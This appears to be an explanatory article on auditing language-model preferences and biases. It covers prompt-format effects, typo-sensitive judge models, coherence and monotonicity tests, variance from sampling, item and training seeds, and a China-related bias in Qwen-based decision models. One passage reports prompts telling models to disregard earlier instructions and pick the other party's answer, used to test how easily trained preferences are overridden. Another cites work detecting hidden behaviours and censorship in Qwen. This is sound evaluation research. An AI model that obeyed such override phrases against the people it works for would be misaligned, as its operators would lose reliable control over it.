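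The tester fitted a Bradley-Terry scale with "Do nothing" set at zero. Each task's rating fell on the same side of zero for both models and in both formats. The sizes of the ratings differed substantially, and for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats didn't overlap. The ratings differed partly because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely.

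The agreement on signs is reassuring, but a model needs little consistency to prefer a poem to a pandemic. Comparisons between nationalities are much closer, so their signs could be less stable. The disagreement on sizes is a bigger concern for exchange rates.

Survey formats have similar effects on larger models. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 opinion questions, reversed the answer scale, and switched between replies in numbers and in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In a separate test with job application letters, asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

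### Spelling mistakes that look like bias

Auditors often use a language model to grade another model's written answers, and a small grader may react to how the text is written. Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) with 3,822 short responses about pairs of named people. A typical question described two employees, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asked who lacked stamina. Four models judged whether each response pointed to the first person, the second person or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and asked the models again.

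| Judge | Changed from neutral to picking a person | Changed from picking a person to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

For Llama, the share of responses that seemed to single someone out rose from about 45% to 51% with the typing errors. For GPT-5.4, the net change was less than 0.2 percentage points. Ryu and colleagues ran the three open models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so sampling noise can't explain the pattern. The pattern also didn't depend on which words they misspelled. In each of four random versions with a mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama made between 253 and 288 changes away from neutral and at most four toward it.

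Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, but can pick a person from a surviving fragment alone. They did not check whether the model picked the person a stereotype would target, so the study measures premature judgments more than prejudice. In the clean text, Llama also picked the second person about twice as often as the first, while GPT-5.4 split its choices almost evenly.

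This sensitivity could create a false difference between groups in an audit. If one group's letters contain more typing errors, a small judge model may rate answers about those letters as more biased. Grading a spell-corrected copy alongside the original would reveal the problem.

### Controls for an audit

An auditor can check for most of these artifacts in one design. Two option orders, two ways of assigning the labels and five wordings, each with and without a neutral option, make 40 versions of each question. Collecting one answer to each version takes about as much compute as running a single version 40 times, but it also shows variation that reruns would miss.

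The gain can be large. Suppose a model's lean towards X varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If W is the number of wordings and n the total number of answers, the standard error of the average lean is roughly

√(0.10² / W + p(1 − p) / n)

When a 70% lean is measured with only one wording, the standard error is still 10 points after 10,000 answers. Spreading just 200 answers across ten wordings reduces it to about 4.5 points.

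One wording should state what happens to the people the model doesn't choose. The labels should include pairs other than A and B, such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue. Changes to the surrounding task need a separate test, because Trhlik and colleagues found that such changes can alter the preferences themselves.

Each group should also appear under more than one name, because the name can change the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded differently to "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". The critic who reworded the exchange-rate prompt also found that GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". A claim that a model values itself above people could therefore depend on which phrase the tester used.

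The auditor can also ask the model to choose between two names for the same group. If the model favored "women" over "females" by 2 to 1, a 2 to 1 ratio between women and men would be no larger than the effect of swapping synonyms.

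## Whether a small model's choices fit together

Repeating or rewording a question tests one answer at a time. An auditor can also check whether a model's answers to different questions fit together, which is called coherence. This check matters for small models because people who dismiss their odd answers as noise are assuming that the models' answers don't fit together.

### What coherence requires

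At a minimum, a model's choices should be transitive, so a model that picks X over Y and Y over Z should also pick X over Z. For a utility function to fit, the strengths of the preferences must be consistent as well as their directions. The choices should also be monotonic, which means that adding more of a good thing should never make an option less likely to be chosen. For example, a model that would rather save one woman than receive a car shouldn't prefer the car to saving ten women. If it did, and it also preferred saving ten women to saving one, its preferences would form a cycle and violate transitivity.

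A model's answers vary, so a test of transitivity needs a rule for what counts as a preference. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tried three rules on five models, which they asked to choose the morally worse of two wrongs. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness, which make 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output scores, so there was no sampling noise.

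The loosest rule requires every pair to agree with a single ranking at least half the time, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. Random choices would meet it far less often, since only about one in 416 possible patterns of 21 choices fits a ranking. When the rule required 90% agreement on every pair, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. Of the two cheap models, Grok 4.1 Fast passed in one of its 12 sets and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

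Another rule allows a model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each question. Suppose it uses the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY equally often. It will pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two thirds of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle even though every answer follows a consistent ranking. A model that switches between roles might behave this way, but only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings.

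Averaging can make choices look more coherent than they are. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the model's ranking or its violations of transitivity. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had complete rankings, which were much alike. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

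| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | None (a circle) |
| Reversed order | 40% | 90% | 90% | Y, X, Z |
| Average | 65% | 90% | 65% | X, Y, Z |

Auditors still have good reason to average over orders, because position bias alone can create a circle in one order. But they should report coherence for each order as well as for the average.

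### Why coherence is evidence but not proof

Coherence is evidence of a disposition, because many separate choices rarely fit one pattern by chance. But it isn't enough to establish one, since a fixed rule such as alphabetical order would also produce a perfectly coherent ranking. A coherent ranking may also have little influence on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when success would bring about an outcome they ranked highly.

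Choices that don't fit together can also reflect a stable disposition. Claude Haiku 4.5's rankings of "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" contradict each other if both labels mean the same people, but they could still come from a stable disposition towards sympathetic wording.

### The case that small models are noisy

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more coherent choices. The open models they tested ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger ones gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the held-out choices. The probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models. On this evidence, an odd ratio from a small model may come from a system with no settled ranking.

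However, the decline in circles may partly restate the finding that larger models are more decisive. Suppose a model ranks X above Y above Z, and follows this ranking with the same probability p on each of the three pairs. The probability that its three answers form a circle is

p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

| How often the model follows its ranking | Chance of a circle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
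| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A model with a faint but perfectly consistent ranking would therefore often produce circles. A rate below 1% requires almost certain answers.

The test may also work less well on small models. If a model follows its ranking 99% of the time, except on the 40% of questions that position decides, its average over both orders falls to 79%. The chance of a circle then rises from 1% to 16%, although its preferences haven't changed. Mazeika and colleagues observed that order effects grow rarer in larger models. Their measure of capability, MMLU, is also a multiple-choice test, so a model that has trouble matching answers to letters would do badly on both MMLU and forced choices.

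*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured position bias on MMLU, where every question has a right answer and preferences don't matter. The researchers put the right answer under A for every question, then under B, C and D. The accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, varied by 15 percentage points depending on the letter, and by 57 points when the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by four points without the examples and two with them.

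The problem shrinks quickly as models grow. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, the variation was 20.7 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3 8B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. So trouble with the format is a good explanation for incoherence in the very smallest models, but a weaker one for models with eight billion parameters or more.

The results on scale are also old, since Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. In Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 tests, the fit no longer separated small models from large ones, and the large DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest accuracy.

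### A harder test with seven-step ladders

To measure monotonicity directly, Ajayi and colleagues used the ladders from their prediction test. Each ladder is a seven-step series of outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the weaker and stronger versions of each outcome. In one ladder, the bottom step is a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes, the middle step is a person being happy, and the top step is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

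Each of the 16 model configurations compared every step with each of the 30 fixed outcomes 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the model picked each of steps one to seven over one fixed outcome. A curve is strictly monotonic if it never falls. GLM-4.5 Hybrid failed when it compared human happiness with saving an alligator, because its preference for happiness fell between steps three and four and again between six and seven.

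The table shows the share of curves that never fell and the share with a significant upward trend on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which allows for some dips.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
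| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Small | Not tested | 59.8% | Not tested | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | No such mode | 81.5% | No such mode |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | No such mode | 83.6% | No such mode |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | Not tested | 87.4% | Not tested |

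Size explains little of the variation. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, which has about three billion parameters, also beat GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Nano without reasoning did worse than every other model except GLM-4.5 Base, which hasn't been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

A high score for strict monotonicity can be misleading, because a flat curve passes the test. A model that always picked the fixed outcome would score 100% without responding to the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score and the lowest share of upward trends, and its average curve was almost flat.

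Nano without reasoning shows the opposite pattern. Its 86.1% for upward trends is probably too high, because the trend test counts all 20 trials of a pairing as separate evidence. At temperature 0, ten repeats of a prompt mostly give the same answer, so each pairing gives little more than two independent answers. The test on held-out pairings avoids this problem by keeping each pairing's 20 trials together. Nano passed that test on 92% of the ladders, after correction for multiple tests, so its choices do depend on how good the outcome is.

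### How real signal can coexist with broken order

A curve can rise clearly overall and still fail the strict test because of one close comparison. The table shows three invented curves.

| How often the model picks steps 1 to 7 | Upward trend | Never falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 0%, 0%, 50%, 0%, 50%, 100%, 100% | Yes | No |
| 100% at every step | No | Yes |

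In the middle row, the model clearly rejects the two weakest versions and clearly accepts the two strongest. The versions in between are about as good as the fixed outcome, so a small difference in wording can decide the choice and cause a dip in the curve, and a single dip is enough to make the whole curve fail.

Small error rates also add up, because a curve has six steps and passes only if none of them falls. If each step independently has an 80% chance of not falling, only 26% of curves will pass. At 90%, 53% will pass. These pass rates are close to the scores of Nano and Mini without reasoning. The calculation is rough, because a dip at one step makes a rise at the next more likely.

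Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture when twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores for monotonicity and transitivity. But moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Rankings stayed fairly stable, so these shifts changed a model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent.

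The result also depends heavily on how researchers measure monotonicity. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed on only 54.1% of Ajayi and colleagues' ladder curves, yet in Zhou and Ackerman's study its fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, with an average rank correlation above 0.997 in each domain. Zhou and Ackerman used explicit numbers and combined thousands of choices before checking the order, so individual dips could average out. Ajayi and colleagues checked each curve separately, and their steps differed in phrases such as "slight pleasantness" and "mild, low-key happiness". Zhou and Ackerman's result is more relevant to an exchange rate, which also uses numbers and pooled choices, while the ladder result is more relevant to a product that relies on single choices.

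Flaws in the ladders may explain some of the dips. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, and just nine of the 146 ladders passed outright. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 115 ladders with inconclusive results, except any that failed another check. They acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

This could explain much of Nano's poor score. When Nano compared two steps from the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 95.8% of the time. If all its errors involved neighbouring steps, it got about 15% of those comparisons wrong. The full GPT-5.4 was right 99% of the time, so it got at most 3.5% of neighbouring comparisons wrong. That is too few errors to explain why more than half of the full model's curves fell somewhere.

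### What reasoning changes

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 33 percentage points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for GPT-5.4, but lowered it by nine points for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Nano with reasoning was more coherent on this measure than GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from flatter curves, since the share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six models tested both ways. Predictions of Nano's choices on held-out pairings did improve, with the AUC rising from 0.85 to 0.94. But when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the steps, the AUC also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68. Much of the improvement therefore came because Nano's choices depended more predictably on which fixed outcome it faced, and less came from the order of the steps.

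Reasoning may also help small models handle the answer format. In the study by Li and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the variation in Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy from 15 points to 5. Reasoning may help less with preferences, which have no right answer to work out.

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out values a model already has, because the gains were smallest where coherence was lowest. GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, there was only one religion ladder, so the rise on religion amounts to one extra curve out of 30.

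### Noise and distillation as explanations

When the models answered without reasoning, average strict monotonicity ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues take this unevenness as evidence that the choices are not noise, and suggest that the models have absorbed real human disagreement about religion and freedom.

But the same noise makes a model pick the worse outcome more often when the outcomes are close in utility. If two outcomes' utilities each vary with a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the better one 98% of the time when their average utilities are 3 apart, but only 56% of the time when they are 0.2 apart. To support the argument, the researchers would need to compare categories with similar utility gaps and use many more ladders on religion and freedom.

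They also point out that the models chose decisively, with win rates near 0% or 100%. But at temperature 0 even a very slight lean gives the same answer every time, so decisive choices don't show firm preferences. A better reason to doubt that ordinary noise is the main cause of the dips is that reruns at temperature 0 differ little. Many of the dips are probably repeatable reactions to small details of wording, which would make them artifacts. Ajayi and colleagues describe a check for whether sampling noise could explain each dip, but they don't report its results by model.

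Their more speculative conjecture is that distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than its teacher. Mini's lead over GPT-5.4 fits this idea, and flat curves don't explain it, because Mini also had more upward trends. But Nano, the smallest of the three, did much worse than GPT-5.4 without reasoning and about the same with it. The study also doesn't establish how OpenAI trained any of them. A proper test would be to distil several students from one open model and compare each with its teacher.

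### Are small models too incoherent to have preferences?

The claim that small models choose inconsistently is false in general. Qwen3.5 9B fits a utility scale about as well as much larger models do, and Llama 3.1 8B kept the steps of the ladders in order more often than GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The claim is most plausible for models of one or two billion parameters, which may not handle the questionnaire properly, and for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. But even Nano responded to the quality of the outcomes on nearly all the ladders. Its results are a reason to distrust its answer to a single close comparison, but not to treat all its preferences as noise.

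None of these studies tested GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano or Claude Haiku 4.5, the small models with the most extreme exchange rates, on the outcomes behind those rates. An auditor could test them by comparing one, ten and a hundred people from each group with the same fixed outcomes. If a model often became less likely to choose an option when it saved more women, its exchange rate between women and men would mean very little. The check is cheap, since the whole ladder test, about 420,000 questions, cost Ajayi and colleagues $4.79 for Nano without reasoning.

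## Random seeds in sampling, test materials and training

A coherence test measures how one set of trained weights answers one set of questions. Chance also plays a part earlier, when a language model writes the questions and when the maker trains the audited model. Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so researchers can rerun a random step with different random numbers by changing its seed. In an audit, "seed" can refer to the seed for sampling answers, writing questions or training the model.

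The sampling seed determines which answer the model gives when several are possible. The item seed determines the test materials, such as invented job applications. The training seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. "We used three seeds" can mean any of these, and stability across sampling seeds is no evidence of stability across training seeds.

### Adding up the variance

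If the three kinds of variation are independent, their variances add up. For a measured preference, such as the share of questions on which a model picks group X,

variance = σ²(training) + σ²(items) / m + p(1 − p) / n

Here m is the number of separately generated sets of test items, n is the total number of answers and p is the chance of picking X. σ(training) is the standard deviation between models that differ only in their training seed, and σ(items) is the standard deviation between sets of items. The training term has no divisor because the auditor has only one trained model.

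Suppose p is 60%, σ(training) is 5 percentage points and σ(items) is 2 points. The table shows the standard error in points, both for a claim about the tested model and for a claim about all models trained the same way.

| Answers | Item sets | Error from sampling | Total error, this model | Total error, all such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
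| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

Collecting more answers reduces only the sampling error. The 2 points of error from the items will shrink only if the auditor generates more sets of items, and the 5 points from training will stay the same however long the test is. Averaging over four separately trained models would halve the training error.

An auditor can estimate how much the choice of test items adds to the variation in results by subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance. If results from several item sets have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and sampling alone would produce 1.5, the choice of items contributes a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²), or 2 points.

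### Regenerated test items

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of item seeds on a simulated hiring task, in which the tested model decided whether to interview a candidate. GPT-4.1 mini wrote two versions of each résumé that differed in one feature, such as the candidate's gender. The feature's effect was the difference between the two interview rates.

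For nine features, the researchers regenerated the versions with three seeds, using about 1,336 résumés each time. They ran Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, at temperature 0, so that the variation would come from the new versions. The table shows six of the nine features, with effects in percentage points.

| Feature of the résumé | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
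| Black candidate | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Female candidate (gender) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| Female candidate (gender identity) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Spanish language ability | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Willingness to relocate | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| Higher education level | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.57 |

Across all nine features, the standard deviation averaged 0.64 points and no effect changed sign, but the variation was large relative to some effects. For the first four features in the table, which had shown up as significant biases in earlier runs, the standard deviation averaged 0.75 points, nearly half the average effect of 1.6. Going by the three seeds alone, a 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 4.0 points for the gender effect and from 1.8 to 2.5 for the effect for Black candidates.

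Some of the agreement on signs could also come from a slight preference for any résumé with something added, since all 27 effects were positive, including those for ordinary qualifications such as Microsoft Office skills. The seeds changed only the rewriting, not the underlying résumés. In the main study, 5% to 20% of pairs typically received different decisions. At those rates, a fresh sample of 1,336 résumés would add a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1.2 points, at least as much as the rewriting did.

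Arcuschin and colleagues also ran their whole procedure, in which a language model proposes the features to test, on loan applications with five seeds, again with Gemma 3 12B. All five runs found a gender bias, four found biases towards fluent English and towards a formal tone, and two found a bias towards ethnic minorities. No two runs found opposite biases. An auditor who ran the procedure only once could easily have missed the ethnicity bias, so a bias missing from such a report may still be in the model.

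### Retrained models

Varying the training seed takes far more compute, because each seed requires training another model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied it for three small base models, text predictors that hadn't yet had the post-training that makes an assistant. The training examples were survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and the share with the Democratic answer ranged from 0% to 100%. The agreement score is the share of the trained model's answers that match the Democratic majority, out of those that match either party's majority.

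Liu and colleagues compared five post-training paths that combine three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to a question and rewards the better ones. They ran each path with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the trainable weights and the answers sampled during GRPO. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, in percentage points.

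| Post-training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO directly after SFT reduced the spread in all three models. Adding it after GRPO gave the smallest spread for Qwen but the largest for Llama and OLMo, so preference optimisation doesn't reliably make training more repeatable. GRPO may add randomness of its own, because the model learns from answers it samples during training.

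The training data mattered much more than the seed. When the Democratic share of the examples rose from 40% to 60%, Llama's score after SFT rose from 26% to 72%, a rise of about eleven times the standard deviation between seeds. The seed could still determine which way the model leans when the data are balanced. If the average score were exactly 50% and the standard deviation 4.2 points, about one run in 20 would lean more than eight points towards one party or the other by chance.

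A preference can recur in every training run and still be an artifact of the test. When Liu and colleagues listed the survey options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to favour certain option numbers along with the opinions.

All of these runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't capture the randomness of pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns from general text. Researchers worried about this randomness before chatbots became popular. Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the early language model BERT trained with different seeds. D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's tests but behave differently in use.

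*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, with only two outliers among the 50 runs, but individual answers were much less similar. On two sets of science questions, kappa between runs, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5. Two versions of a model can therefore reach the same score while getting different questions right. The largest of these models is about a twentieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so this kappa value may not apply to models in commercial use.

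The runs also differed widely on tests of gender bias. According to van der Wal and colleagues, this probably reflects small or poorly written tests rather than real differences in bias. But every run answered the same items, so the differences in answers came from training. A small test can't show whether a model that looks biased on those sentences would look biased on others. The variance formula leaves out this interaction between model and items, because it assumes that a change of items affects every trained model equally.

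Some behaviours depend on the seed far more than others, so stability in one is weak evidence of stability in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. With all three training seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), by contrast, found almost no change in an internal measure of social bias across three fine-tuning runs of a Llama model.

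### Accidents of training

Suppose a maker trains the same model ten times, and five of the resulting models favour women and five favour men. The maker releases one that picks the woman 65% of the time. Nothing in the data or the method explains the direction, so the preference is an accident of training.

But variation between training seeds is no reason to dismiss a finding about the present model. A company that uses this model to choose between job applicants will keep getting the 65% until the maker replaces the weights. The definition of a disposition doesn't mention causes, so a preference that persists across rewordings and predicts new choices meets it even if it arose by chance.

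Training ten models with different seeds helps to explain the preference. If all ten favoured women, the maker should look for the cause in the data or the training method, since retraining with a new seed would probably change nothing. If half favoured women and half favoured men, the maker could train several models and release the one closest to neutral. That model would need a new audit, because it might differ from the others in ways the first test didn't measure.

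Training seeds also matter for predicting how later models will behave, because a preference that arose by accident in one model gives little reason to expect the same preference in its successor. Evidence from one trained model is enough to show that a checkpoint favours women, but showing that a company's training makes models favour women requires evidence from several.

An accidental preference may be shallow and so matter less, but it still affects every user whose prompt does not override it. Experiments by Liu and colleagues give some support to the idea that such preferences are shallow, since models with similar preferences differed in how easily a prompt could override them. When told to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, Llama models that had favoured Democrats since the first stage of training switched in 14% of cases, while those that had started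 neutral and come to favour Democrats in a second stage switched in 39%. These preferences were trained deliberately, though, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for accidental ones.

### What outsiders can compare

An outside auditor can't retrain GPT-5 Mini. The closest substitute is to test models that share part of its history, such as other sizes from the same family, later versions, and models built on the same base.

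Comparing two sizes of the same model can help auditors judge whether a bias is an accident. In their main tests, Arcuschin and colleagues found that formal language raised loan approval rates by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, and they reported no such bias for the other five models. In university admissions, White-sounding names lowered acceptance by 5.8 points for the smaller Gemma and 4.7 for the larger. An accident would be unlikely to recur in both models, so the likely cause is something they share, such as data or training methods.

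The same reasoning applies to exchange rates. GPT-5 also favoured women, though less than GPT-5 Mini did. The direction of Mini's preference therefore probably has a shared cause, but the size of its 4.35 to 1 ratio may be specific to Mini. Disagreement between sibling models is harder to interpret because they differ in size and often in training data, so a preference found in only one could be an accident or an effect of those differences.

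Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if one learned from another. Liu and colleagues trained student models of one to three billion parameters on larger teacher models' answers to puzzles, general knowledge questions and maths problems, none of which concerned opinions. On average, students of teachers with opposite preferences were still 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, compared with 63 points between the teachers. A preference that one large model acquired by chance could therefore reappear, much weaker, in several small ones. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case outside the laboratory, in which Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's censorship of political questions carried over to models distilled from it.

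In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide the most direct evidence about models with a shared base. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did, and the seed added little variation. Preferences between groups of people may not follow the same pattern, but the result gives auditors a reason to check which base model a small model was built on.

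### China-related bias in decision models built on Qwen

Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a common base for other models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* puts its downloads at more than 3 billion. Several companies have turned Qwen models into decision models, which make quick choices for other software, such as whether to allow a request. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announces two such models for fast classification and use in agents.

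*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of 17 such models, which together had about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Hirundo is a company that publishes modified versions of these models. Each model rated 496 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair about China and the other about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The gap is how much more restrictive the model was towards the request about China, on a scale of 0 to 100.

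| Qwen base | Models | Gap for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 1.3, 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 11.6, 11.9, 14.1, 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 11.4, 11.4, 12.0, 15.8, 20.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 1 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5 | 10.1, 12.2, 12.2, 16.0, 23.1 |

Sixteen of the 17 gaps are above 10. On the same pairs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions had a gap of −0.2 and Google's Gemini Decision 1 had one of 5.1. The Qwen-based models come from eight vendors, and accidents in each vendor's training are very unlikely to have all shifted the gap in the same direction, so the shared base is a much better explanation.

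The base model doesn't explain all of the bias. The d3 models from vLLM Semantic Router have the largest gap on each of the three bases they use, so something that vendor does probably adds to it. Hirundo ran each model with its vendor's own setup, so the cause could be the instructions rather than the weights. Joey-1, from Base Labs, has a gap of 1.3, while a StartLux Labs model on the same base has a gap of 11.0. Joey-1 is also the more accurate of the two on a public benchmark, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain its small gap. A Qwen base makes the bias likely, but a buyer still has to test the particular model.

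Hirundo also released an adapter that alters only the Qwen part of each model. The adapter cut the gap by 46% to 82% in the 16 models with a large gap. Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen rather than from the vendors' data. The reduction alone doesn't establish this, because an adapter designed to remove a behaviour might suppress it whatever its source.

Hirundo wrote the test, ran it and offers the remedy, and no outsider appears to have repeated the test on these decision models. However, Cloudflare's model card labels Clef as a Qwen3.8 model, and there is independent evidence about Qwen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes adjusting the Qwen2.5 base model until its internal activity matched that of the assistant version on harmless text. The match held on other topics but broke down on politically sensitive prompts about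 China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such breakdown, which suggests the difference comes from Alibaba's post-training.

Later generations behave similarly. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the public research project SpeechMap that open Qwen3 models widely censored criticism of China. It also reports that Interpretic AI, another company that publishes modified models, judged that Qwen3.8 27B censored 98 of its answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese. A tendency that persists from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8 is very unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and the next Qwen model will probably have it unless Alibaba changes its methods.

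Some China-related bias may have a source common to many models. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence answers about China. The article also reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing when the questions were in Chinese. This could explain part of Gemini's gap of 5.1 and a similar part of the gaps in the Qwen-based models.

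The item seed is still untested because every gap in the table comes from the same 496 pairs. The original decision models are free to download, so an auditor could write new pairs and rerun the comparison without Hirundo's help.

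## Significance tests across many categories

Hirundo measured one bias in 17 models. Preference audits more often test one model for many biases, for example towards 40 nationalities, religions and occupations. The more categories an auditor tests, the more of them will look biased by chance.

A significance test gives each category a p-value, the probability of a lean at least as large as the observed one if the model had no preference. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For a model with no preferences, 40 tests would produce on average 40 × 0.05 = 2 significant results. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

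Suppose that four of the 40 preferences are real and that the test has 80% power, so it detects a real preference 80% of the time. On average, it will detect 3.2 of the four and wrongly flag 5% of the other 36, or 1.8. So 1.8 of every 5 significant results, or 36%, are false. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, reached the same figure for tests of candidate drugs.

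The 36% figure depends on what share of the preferences are real. In *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, Loiselle and Ramchandra replied that if 55% of the effects are real, only 5% of significant results are false. The table shows the share of significant results that are false at both levels of power.

| Categories with a real preference | False share, 80% power | False share, 20% power |
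|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
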